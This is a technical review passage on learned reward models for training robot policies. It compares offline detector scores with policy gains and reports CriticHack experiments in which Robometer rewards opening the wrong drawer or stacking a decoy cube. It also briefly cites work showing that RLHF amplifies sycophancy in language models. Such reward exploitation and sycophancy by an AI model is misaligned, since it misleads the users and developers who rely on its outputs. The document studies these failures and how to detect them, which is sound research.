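*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where rewards with similar benchmark scores produced policies with different success rates. Its method has a general-purpose model describe a video without being told the task, then score the description against a written definition of success. With Gemini 3 Flash, the method roughly matched Robometer and RoboReward on reward benchmarks. In offline reinforcement learning on two tasks performed with two arms, *D&A* reports success rates 15% and 45% higher than with the other rewards tested, which included Robometer and TOPReward. Memmel and colleagues attribute the difference to Robometer and TOPReward giving similar rewards to good and poor chunks of action.

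If that explanation is right, an offline score for this setting should test changes in progress. Cao and colleagues measure how often a model's score drops after a failure and rises again when the robot recovers. On the airplane task, the released Robometer passed this test 57.9% of the time, about the same as random scores would, and a version retrained on labels like Grana's passed 70.2% of the time. They did not train a policy with the retrained version, so it is unknown whether this measure predicts policy performance better than RMSE does.

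## Success-detection scores compared with training gains

Four experiments report both classification scores, such as AUROC or precision and recall, and the results of training policies by trial and error. In two of them, the scores match the training gains only loosely. The other two help explain why. Rewarding a failure and missing a success can do very different amounts of damage, but accuracy on a balanced test set weights both errors equally.

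### Small gains in ManiSkill3

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-VL, each to give a different reward. The completion model gives a yes-or-no verdict on the current image. The progress model picks one of eleven levels from 0 to 1. The contrastive model gives +1 or −1, depending on whether the current image is closer to the goal than an earlier one. They compared the completion and progress models with simulator signals on 80 ManiSkill3 rollouts, some from the base policy and some from policies after training.

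| Reward model | AUROC, base policy's rollouts | AUROC, trained policy's rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.660 | 0.795 |
| Progress | 0.874 | 0.950 |

The reward models stayed the same, so the higher AUROC comes from the rollouts. Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to the trained policy reaching successful and nearly finished states more often. The increase is mildly reassuring, because a policy that had learned to exploit errors in its reward would probably have lowered the AUROC. But it also means AUROC depends on which policy produced the rollouts, and before training a developer has only rollouts from the base policy.

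The team then trained the base policy with each reward for about 768,000 steps. They also trained policies with rewards from the original Qwen3-VL, using the same prompts. The base policy succeeded 55.6% of the time, and training with the simulator's own reward raised this to 60.7%.

| Reward | Offline score, original | Offline score, fine-tuned | Success, original | Success, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
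| Completion | accuracy 69.2% | 69.4% | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| Contrastive | Kendall's tau 0.257 | 0.296 | 53.3% | 56.6% |
| Progress | MAE 0.378 | 0.302 | 54.4% | 58.9% |

The offline scores predict policy performance fairly well here. The progress model had a higher AUROC than the completion model, and the policy trained on it performed better. Fine-tuning improved the offline scores of the contrastive and progress models and the policies trained on them, but it made little difference to the completion model's score or policy.

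However, the simulator's own reward added only 5.1 percentage points, so useful rewards are hard to tell apart. Judging by the variation between the five evaluation runs, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 1.9 points between the progress and completion models about 20% of the time. Even the progress model's lead over the base policy would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Reliably detecting the 1.9-point gap would take about 10,000 attempts per policy, and those attempts would still cover only one trained policy per reward.

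Even when a policy has little room to improve, that does not limit how much a reward can lower its success rate. In the same setting, policies trained with RoboReward 8B and TOPReward succeeded 53.4% and 51.1% of the time, both below the base policy, while the one trained with Robometer succeeded 57.4% of the time. TOPReward's policy did worse than Robometer's even though Chen and colleagues had measured a higher VOC for TOPReward.

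The way the team used a reward also affected success. To save computation, they queried the reward model only every few steps and held its value in between. Lengthening the interval from 5 steps to 16 lowered success with the contrastive model from 57.1% to 52.6%, even though the model, and therefore its offline score, was the same. This drop was bigger than most of the differences between rewards. Adding the three outputs gave 55.3% success, less than any of them alone. The contrastive output has twice the range of the other two, so it may have dominated the sum.

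There was more room for improvement on real robots. The team collected 60 rollouts per task from the base policy and scored them with the original or the fine-tuned progress model. They repeated the best rollouts in the training data, cut others short soon after their highest score, and dropped the worst. Then they trained a policy to imitate the resulting data and tested it 60 times per task.

| Task | Base policy | Original Qwen3-VL | Fine-tuned model |
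|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe in bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can on cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The fine-tuned model, which had the lower MAE, improved the policy on all four tasks. The original model raised success by 87 percentage points on the tissue task and lowered it by 28 points on the drawer task. A single average error cannot predict effects that differ this much between tasks, and Wu and colleagues do not report offline scores for each task.

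### Precision and recall on four LIBERO suites

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* compares two success detectors on four LIBERO suites, each with ten simulated tasks. The suites have new arrangements of objects (Spatial), new objects (Object), new goals (Goal) and longer sequences (Long). The policies train inside a world model, which generates the video a camera would record after each robot action. The base policy had learned from one demonstration per task.

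One detector was an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL, which judged each video five times and had to find success at least four times. The other was Robometer, whose training data included these suites. The team tested both on about 10,000 rollouts per suite from the real simulator. They report precision, recall and F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Suite | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
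|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| Object | Robometer | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Goal | Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% | 35.0% |
| Goal | Robometer | 27.5% | 8.9% | 13.4% |

The paper describes Qwen3-VL's scores on the Spatial and Long suites as strong and Robometer's as unexpectedly lower. The next table shows how many percentage points each detector added to the base policy's success rate. The general world model was not trained on any of the four suites, while the adapted one was also trained on ten demonstrations from the suite being evaluated.

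| Suite | Better offline | Qwen3-VL, general | Robometer, general | Qwen3-VL, adapted | Robometer, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen3-VL | +9.4 | +13.8 | +17.8 | +18.4 |
| Object | Robometer | −0.4 | +3.6 | +10.0 | +18.4 |
| Goal | Qwen3-VL | +4.6 | +9.6 | +6.0 | +1.0 |
| Long | Qwen3-VL | +10.6 | +1.8 | +10.6 | +1.6 |

The detector with the better offline scores trained the better policy in five of the eight comparisons, barely more than the four expected by chance. But each success rate comes from 500 attempts, so a gap of less than about six points could be due to chance. Only three gaps are larger, two on Long and one on Object, and in all three the detector with the better offline scores trained the better policy.

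Comparing suites is harder. The paper attributes the small gains on Goal to poor reward scores on that suite. However, in the general world model, Qwen3-VL brought a larger gain on Goal than on Object, even though its F1 was far higher on Object. This was probably because the generated videos of unfamiliar objects were so poor. Goal may also be harder to improve on with any reward. When the team trained policies in the real simulator with ground-truth rewards, using about 2,500 attempts per suite, success rose by 32.4 points on Object but only 13.0 on Goal. With Qwen3-VL and the team's best world model, the gains were similar, at 33.4 and 11.2 points.

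Robometer's precision on Goal is 27.5%, which may be worse than chance. The base policy succeeds on 52% of Goal attempts, so if the test rollouts were similar, rewarding rollouts at random would have had a precision of 52%. Yet the policies trained with Robometer did not get worse. One possible reason is that the training algorithm compares rollouts only within groups of eight for the same task. If a detector accepts every attempt at one task, those false positives cancel out in training but still lower its overall precision.

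The world model can generate a video in which a failed grasp appears to work, and this offline test can't measure the false positives that result. To catch them, the team generated a second video for each rollout that Qwen3-VL accepted, using the same actions but different random noise, and discarded the rollout if Qwen3-VL rejected the second video. This check raised the average gain from 6.0 to 8.9 points in the general world model and from 11.1 to 13.7 in the adapted one. The detector and its offline scores did not change, so the improvement probably came from removing false positives.

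### Two detectors with the same accuracy

An invented example shows why the type of error matters. Two detectors each make 20 mistakes on a test set of 100 successes and 100 failures, so both are 90% accurate. The lenient one accepts 98 successes and 18 failures, while the strict one accepts 82 successes and 2 failures.

Now suppose that a base policy succeeds 5% of the time. If p is its success rate, t the share of successes that a detector accepts and f the share of failures that it accepts, then

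precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In 1,000 rollouts, the base policy produces 50 successes and 950 failures.

| | Lenient detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Successes rewarded | 49 | 41 |
| Failures rewarded | 171 | 19 |
| Rewarded rollouts that are real successes | 22% | 68% |

With the lenient detector, almost four out of five rewards go to failures. The strict detector misses eight more successes but rewards 152 fewer failures. If half of the attempts succeeded, precision would be 84% for the lenient detector and 98% for the strict one, so the lenient detector is least reliable early in training, when successes are rare.

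Low precision need not ruin training, as Baumli and colleagues showed with CLIP detectors. It is more dangerous when the false positives all reward one behavior, as with wrong-object failures. Suppose all 171 of the lenient detector's false positives come from rollouts where the gripper hovers over the target, and the detector accepts hovering every time. A hovering rollout is then slightly more likely to be rewarded than a successful one, and hovering is already more than three times as common as success, so training will probably reinforce it.

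Missed successes reduce how often the right behavior is rewarded, but they don't reward a wrong one. A policy could still exploit the strict detector if the detector's 19 false positives were all of one kind, but it would have to pick up a behavior that makes up 2% of its rollouts instead of 17%.

### False positives in three games

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives harm learning more than false negatives. They trained agents on Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game), *Montezuma's Revenge* (an Atari platform game) and a Minigrid task that requires touching objects in the right order. They fine-tuned CLIP on recordings from each game, then used it to reward agents for matching the lines of a written walkthrough, in addition to the game's own reward.

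The table shows results for a version of the reward that takes several frames at a time as input. The agent's score combines its success rates on all the subtasks in a game.

| Game | Precision | Recall | Agent's score, game reward only | Agent's score, with CLIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 0.98 | 0.97 | 16.8 | 10.8 |
| Montezuma | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| Minigrid | 0.73 | 0.98 | 24.9 | 19.4 |

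The reward had its highest precision in Crafter, where it also did the most harm relative to the original score. Huang and colleagues explain that false positives are much more common in the situations agents reach during training than in the validation data. In Montezuma, for example, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

The Crafter result is ambiguous evidence, though. The team note that a fixed walkthrough suits Crafter badly because it doesn't tell the agent what to do when zombies attack, so an error-free reward might have hurt too. The reported precision is also uncertain, because the paper gives an F1 of 0.85 for the same model, but the reported precision and recall imply 0.98.

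To separate the two types of error, the team replaced CLIP with simulated rewards based on positions taken directly from the game. Agents had to get through three rooms of Montezuma, and some also received a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Added reward | Agents that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Correct walkthrough reward | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and correct walkthrough reward | 100% |
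| Novelty bonus and small rewards for coming near each target | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and rewards for steps in any order | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues treat training with only the novelty bonus as a case where the walkthrough reward misses every success. By that reading, false negatives did not lower the agents' success, while false positives lowered it a lot. Agents that could earn rewards in any order kept walking towards the exit door without its key.

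In another simulated test, the team either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added small wrong rewards at the same percentage of map locations. The wrong rewards did more damage, but the comparison is uneven because a map has many more locations than subgoals.

Their theoretical argument uses an existing bound on the harm from a misleading estimate of future reward. Let h(s) be the estimate in state s, V\*(s) the highest true value that any policy can reach from s, and Ṽ\*(s) the highest value once h is part of the reward. The harm is at most (1 − β)γ(U + O), where β sets how little training relies on h, and

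U = E[Σ (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V\*(sₜ) − h(sₜ))], over the rollouts of the best policy

O = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (h(sₜ) − Ṽ\*(sₜ))], over the rollouts of the policy in training

Underestimates raise U, which depends on the best policy's rollouts, while overestimates raise O, which depends on the rollouts of the policy being trained. Training pushes that policy toward states with high estimates, so an overestimate can attract more visits and raise O further. Underestimates have no such effect on U, because the best policy's rollouts do not change. If h is conservative enough in every state, O is never positive and only U limits the harm. This supports the claim about false positives but does not prove it, since a larger upper bound allows more harm but does not guarantee it. U also grows as h falls, so false negatives can allow more harm too.

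Huang and colleagues then changed the reward to reduce false positives. The new version rewards each instruction only once and only above a high threshold, and it gives smaller rewards for instructions it often marks as complete. The agent's score rose from 19.4 to 33.6 in Minigrid but fell from 10.8 to 9.4 in Crafter, where agents have to repeat actions such as drinking. They also acknowledge that their tasks, in which true rewards are extremely rare, may exaggerate the effect of false positives.

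### Demo2Reward: choosing instructions with fewer false positives

Gumbsch and colleagues built this asymmetry into Demo2Reward, their method for rewriting a success detector's instruction. In their opening example, a robot had to put a nut on a peg, and Qwen3-VL judged success at every step. The learned reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

In Demo2Reward, a second model proposes new instructions, and the team tests each on clips from three to ten demonstrations. A clip that stops before the task is finished counts as a failure. The method keeps the instruction with the highest value of

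TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR is the share of failures that the detector rejects and TPR the share of successes that it accepts. Rejecting one more percent of failures is worth as much as accepting a hundred more percent of successes.

The new instructions for the Robomimic can and nut tasks could train better policies despite missing more successes, because they produced no false positives in the clips. For a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, the base-rate formula gives the original instructions a precision of 17% on the can task and 56% on the nut task. The new instructions would have 100% precision on both. These figures are rough because an unfinished expert demonstration may look quite different from a policy's failure.

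The team also trained a real robot to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, success was 20% higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and about the same as with ground-truth rewards. In their preprint, Gumbsch and colleagues attributed the original instruction's weaker result to frequent false positives. The journal version omits this explanation, and neither version reports the detector's error rates on the robot.

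### When a detector rewards nothing

A detector can avoid every false positive by rejecting everything. In a MetaWorld task where the robot had to pull a box with a stick, the detector with the original instruction accepted none of the successes or failures in the clips. Demo2Reward found an instruction that reduced false negatives, so that the detector accepted 41.3% of the successes and still none of the failures.

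Demo2Reward can have the same problem. Its formula gives a value of 1.00 both to a detector that rejects everything and to one that accepts every success and only 1% of failures. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovered once it reached an instruction that made the detector reject everything, so they ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* reports a similar problem with a small classifier trained on ten demonstrations per suite. At the original threshold of 0.9, the classifier accepted almost no rollouts, so it gave almost no reward. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 produced policies that did worse than the base policy, by an average of 11.7 points in the general world model and 3.4 in the adapted one.

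Such a detector can still score well on plain accuracy. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, a detector that always answers no labels 95% of the policy's rollouts correctly. The lenient detector from the earlier example labels only 83% correctly, although it at least gives the policy something to learn from.

When a policy trains on groups of eight rollouts, missed successes can remove the training signal. The world-model team's algorithm discards any group whose rollouts all get the same reward, because such a group has no reward variance. If the policy again succeeds 5% of the time and there are no false positives, the strict detector, which accepts 82% of successes, rewards at least one success in 28% of groups. That share falls to 2.6% if the detector accepts only 6.7% of successes, as Demo2Reward's new instruction did on the Robomimic nut task. It falls to zero, so the policy learns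 nothing, if the detector accepts none.

A detector can therefore be stricter when the policy has something else to learn from. In Montezuma, missing every success was harmless only because the novelty bonus also guided the agent. Without the bonus, only agents that received the walkthrough reward reached the goal. The policies of Gumbsch and colleagues could learn from demonstrations with correct reward labels, which may be why a detector that missed more than 90% of successes was still useful.

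## CriticHack: an accurate reward that trains the wrong behaviour

A rising success rate can hide a change in how a policy fails. In CriticHack, published in October 2026, Luo and colleagues trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using learned rewards that looked accurate offline. After training, the arm opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the upper drawer by mistake more often. Neither the reward's overall AUROC nor the success rate showed this increase in errors.

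### Two tasks with labels from the simulator

In the drawer task, the upper drawer starts partly open. A rollout is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if it fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The remaining rollouts are "other failures", most of which make little progress.

In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block. In a wrong-object failure, it puts a decoy cube there instead. The decoy is either blue or a shade of red very close to the target's.

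The labels come from joint positions and contacts in the simulator, which are never given to the reward models, so errors in the reward cannot distort the outcome counts.

The policies are diffusion policies. The main experiments used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust all 252 million parameters of the network that generates the actions. This lets the policy change more than DSRL does, the method that Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues used in their robot tests. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt.

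The team compared three main rewards on the drawer task:

- Robometer's success probability at the last of eight video frames
- RoboReward-8B's expected score on its scale from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1
- a ground-truth reward equal to the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm, with a maximum of 1

They also tried the reward from Robometer's published training recipe, which combines progress at every step with a success test that ends the attempt.

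### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

The base policy had trained on demonstrations but never on a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
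| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
| Robometer's own recipe | 3 | +5.7 (2.5 to 8.9) | +11.1 (7.7 to 14.5) |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |

After Robometer training, about 27% of rollouts succeeded and 25% opened the wrong drawer. A developer who counted only successes would have seen a clear improvement, but the share of failures that involved the wrong drawer had doubled, from 17% to 34%.

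This evidence is stronger than that from most of the experiments so far because the training runs were repeated. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by between −0.4 and +4.1 points in the five ground-truth runs. If the reward made no difference, the two groups would separate like this, without any overlap, less than 1% of the time. Three more runs with each reward, on a second machine, gave similar results. Over all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures and 4.5 points less success than the ground truth.

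Even the added successes were less clean. Over the eight Robometer runs, about half of the gain in success came from rollouts in which the robot opened both drawers, compared with about a quarter under the ground-truth reward.

Liang and colleagues had found Robometer more reliable than RoboReward, whose weaker results they blamed on its giving top scores to attempts on the wrong object. But Robometer made the same mistake on the drawer task. In rollouts from a related set of experiments, the success test in Robometer's recipe accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of real successes. It also accepted the failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for real successes. This makes the failures more rewarding, because every step is penalised.

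The team repeated the experiment on another drawer layout, starting from a second base policy that had already trained on both learned rewards. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while training on a version of the ground-truth reward lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6 points. The team then compared each test rollout before and after Robometer training. Over the five runs, 302 rollouts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Most of the new wrong-object failures therefore came from rollouts that had previously achieved little.

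### The same policies on a Franka arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm without further training. They built a cabinet to match the simulation and ran 120 trials per condition, split equally among three training runs for each reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
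| Trained on ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies had 14.2 points more wrong-object failures than the ground-truth policies, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The robot trials give weaker evidence about success, which rose 6.7 points under Robometer with an interval that includes zero. The evidence that success and wrong-object failures rise together therefore comes mainly from the simulator.

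### How an AUROC of 0.85 hid the problem

Robometer's overall AUROC of 0.850 on the base policy's rollouts gave no warning because it averages over two very different kinds of failure.

The 512 rollouts contained 88 successes (S), 72 wrong-object failures (W) and 352 other failures (N). The chance that a randomly chosen failure is a wrong-object failure is

λ = 72/(72 + 352) = 0.170

Let A(S,W) be the chance that a random success scores above a random wrong-object failure, and A(S,N) the same chance for other failures. A random failure belongs to W with probability λ and to N with probability 1 − λ, so the overall AUROC is

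A = λ·A(S,W) + (1 − λ)·A(S,N)

For Robometer, A(S,W) was 0.539 and A(S,N) was 0.914:

A = 0.170 × 0.539 + 0.830 × 0.914 = 0.850

The easy failures supply most of the total. Had Robometer scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Had it scored every one of them below every success, it would have been 0.93. A developer who saw 0.85 could not have told how Robometer treated wrong-object failures without splitting the score. (*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on machine learning in medicine, uses a similar split to compare groups.)

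The overall score also depends on the policy, as Wu and colleagues' results showed. If the two parts stayed the same while the share of wrong-object failures rose from 17% to 34%, the AUROC would fall from 0.85 to 0.79 with no change in the reward model.

On the second drawer layout, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Over nearly 21,000 rollouts from before, during and after training, A(S,W) was 0.372, while the overall AUROC was 0.813. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts were wrong-object failures.

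To find the cause, the team rescored 3,584 stored rollouts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell to almost zero, so they do depend on the type of task. With "open the top drawer", rollouts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer evidently responded to a drawer being opened, regardless of which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer rollouts higher, but by a smaller margin (4.91 against 4.83 out of 5).

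Robometer did learn from mismatched videos and instructions, but these came from different tasks. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

### Which rollouts become more common

Wrong-object failures increased with training even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes on average on the first drawer layout. Explaining the increase requires both the weak A(S,W) and a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base policy.

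Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the base policy produces rollout τ, and π(τ) the probability under the trained policy. The goal is to maximise

E[r(τ)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over the trained policy's rollouts. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the same rollouts. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. A large β keeps the trained policy close to the base policy, and a small β lets it pursue reward more aggressively.

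The best solution is

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β)/Z, or π\*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β)

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rollout keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain this result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof for whole rollouts.

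The proof begins by solving the formula for the reward:

r(τ) = β·log(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β·log Z

Substituting this into the goal turns it into

β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice.

The same formula gives the new share of any class of outcome c, such as wrong-object failures. If p₀(c) is its old share, the new one is

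p(c) = p₀(c) · (average of exp(r/β) within c) / (average of exp(r/β) over all rollouts)

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Writing m(c) for the mean reward of the class and m for the mean over all rollouts gives

p(c) ≈ p₀(c)·[1 + (m(c) − m)/β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average reward of the rollouts it competes with. In the drawer experiments, wrong-object failures compete with every other kind of rollout, so the average is taken over all rollouts.

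On the base policy's rollouts, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all rollouts. Wrong-object failures scored 0.03 below successes but 0.29 above the overall mean, so the rule predicts that both will increase. The three means imply a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures.

A simplified calculation treats the reward as constant within each class. The weights are then exp(0.64/β), exp(0.61/β) and exp(0.18/β). With β = 0.5, they are 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43. Multiplying each weight by the class's old share and dividing by the sum of these products gives the row for 1/β = 2 in the table.

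| 1/β | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 18.4% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.0% |

The measured shares after Robometer training were about 27%, 25% and 48%, close to the row for 1/β = 2. This is only rough support for the theory, because the calculation doesn't fix β in advance, but a single value of β reproduces both changes fairly well.

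In the last row, wrong-object failures become rarer again. Once the other failures have disappeared, the average score rises above 0.61, and even a small lead for successes is enough to displace wrong-object failures. Ranking successes slightly higher would therefore help only after very strong optimisation.

Strong optimisation may not help even then, because in practice scores vary within each class. Suppose half of the wrong-object failures score 1.00 and half score 0.22. Their mean is still 0.61, so the prediction for weak optimisation doesn't change. But at 1/β = 10, wrong-object failures would make up 93% of rollouts instead of 37%, because the highest scores dominate the average of exp(r/β).

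Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same rule for language models that learn to agree with a user's false belief. They also warn that a few very high scores can reverse the rule's prediction when optimisation is strong. To test the rule, they drew several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on questions where agreeing answers had the higher mean reward, and reduced it on the others. They only selected among finished answers, whereas Luo and colleagues trained new policies.

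### Stacking predictions made before training

The team already knew the drawer result when they explained it. For a fairer test, they predicted the results of three stacking experiments before running them.

The base policy learned from 48 demonstrations, half stacking the target cube and half the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by its position on the table, so swapping the cubes usually changed which one it stacked. Training that changes the preferred position therefore replaces target stacks with decoy stacks, or the reverse. The relevant comparison is between the mean scores of target stacks and decoy stacks, and the average over all rollouts would be misleading.

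Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position. With a near-red decoy, this effect was larger than the difference in score between stacking the right cube and the wrong one.

| Target's position and decoy | Mean score, decoy stacks | Mean score, target stacks | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | more decoy stacks | 20% → 69% |
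| Second, near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| First, near-red and blue | about 0.45 | 0.67 | no increase | 18% → 0% |

The rule's predictions were correct in all three experiments, each with three Robometer training runs. Where the rule predicted an increase in decoy stacks, policies trained with Robometer made 68.8 points more of them than policies trained with a ground-truth reward for stacking the target (interval 61.0 to 76.9). In the other two experiments, training with Robometer eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to 88% and 84%. The same reward model, policy and training method could therefore give nearly ideal or very bad results, depending on where the cubes stood.

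The experiment with both decoys was the hardest test of the theory. With the near-red decoy alone, Robometer scored decoy stacks above target stacks, so a separate calculation for each colour predicts fewer target stacks in those scenes. But the policy makes one choice of position for both colours, and Robometer scored the blue decoy very low. The team therefore predicted that the combined preference would favour the target with either decoy. After training, the target's share of stacks rose by 52 percentage points in the near-red scenes and 47 in the blue ones.

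The rule worked here, but applying it takes judgement. Someone who did not know how the policy chose between cubes could have made the wrong comparison and predicted the opposite.

### Forecasting the size of the change

The team also ran 20 training runs that needed less compute. These left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained a small selector to choose one of 24 fixed noise sequences, each of which made the policy behave somewhat differently. With only 24 options, the exponential formula can give the best selector almost exactly. The runs used both tasks, two reinforcement learning algorithms, and either Robometer or LIV, an older reward that measures how well an image matches a sentence.

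Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs. The team compared predicted with measured changes in 26 settings, each a drawer run or a stacking run tested with one decoy. The rank correlation was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. These correlations are strong, but the predictions were not complete forecasts, because the team chose β to match the reward gain each run had actually reached.

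A simpler measure, which needs no β, is how far the mean reward of wrong-object failures lies above the average reward before training. Across the drawer runs with Robometer, this gap had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured increase in wrong-object failures. The part of the AUROC that compares successes with wrong-object failures should reveal the problem, but its correlation was only 0.10, so it did not rank the runs by severity.

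However, the comparison covers only five runs, and a random ordering of five would reach a rank correlation of 0.80 or more about one time in 15. Wrong-object failures also increased in all five runs, so they cannot show whether either number distinguishes harmful rewards from harmless ones. The stacking experiments provide better evidence on that question.

Some of the selectors also showed ordinary overoptimization. In one run with 64 test rollouts, the mean Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Training had concentrated on the highest-scoring noise sequences, most of which led to the wrong drawer. Here the developer would at least have noticed the falling success rate.

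In the main drawer experiments, the formula usually predicted the direction of a change correctly, but not always its size. For Robometer on the first layout, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. For a success classifier trained on simulator labels, it predicted a 33.3-point rise in success, about twice the measured 15.9. The formula only changes how often existing rollouts occur, while full training can also create new behaviour.

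### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that a developer can run on a reward before using it:

1. Run the base policy and record its rollouts.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the rollouts with the reward under test.
4. Compare the mean reward of wrong-object failures with the mean of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to increase them.

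The check needs one batch of labelled rollouts and no policy training. In a simulator the labels are automatic, and on a real robot a person can label the rollouts by watching the videos. The table shows the drawer results. The last column is the percentage-point change in wrong-object failures compared with ground-truth training.

| Reward | Mean, wrong-object failures | Mean, all rollouts | Increase predicted? | Difference from ground truth |
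|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, first layout | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes | +9.2 ± 3.8 |
| RoboReward-8B, first layout | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | +9.7 ± 3.5 |
| Robometer's recipe, first layout | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | +9.2 ± 3.6 |
| Robometer, second layout | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes | +5.3 ± 2.8 |
| Re-rendered Robometer, first layout | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 0.0 ± 2.9 |

Including four stacking experiments, the check was correct in all nine cases. The team made seven of these predictions before training. The exceptions were for the two drawer experiments with ordinary Robometer, which came first.

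Comparing wrong-object failures only with successes would have worked less well, because all three rewards would have passed. On the first layout, the mean score for successes was slightly higher than for wrong-object failures under Robometer and its recipe, and the two means were equal under RoboReward-8B.

The size of the gap predicts harm poorly across rewards. The recipe's gap was 0.07 and Robometer's was 0.29, yet wrong-object failures rose by about the same amount with both. One reason is that the training algorithm rescales each batch of rewards to a standard spread, so small differences in the raw scores can have large effects.

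The check also agreed with the robot results. On videos of the base policy's 120 real trials, Robometer averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall. This confirms that the scoring error also appears in real images. It does not test training on a real robot, because the policies had trained in simulation.

### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

If the check predicts harm, the developer has to change the reward, because training more gently only delays the harm. On the second layout, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of Robometer training, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40.

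Another possible fix is to score each video with both "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer", then subtract one score from the other. This made the ranking worse because Robometer gave successes a higher score under the wrong instruction than under the right one. The AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures fell to 0.19.

The team addressed this by changing the images. After each attempt, they restored the simulator to the moment of each reward frame, put every object the instruction did not name back in its starting position, and rendered the frame again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new video showed the same arm movement with that drawer in its original place. Robometer then scored the new video as usual.

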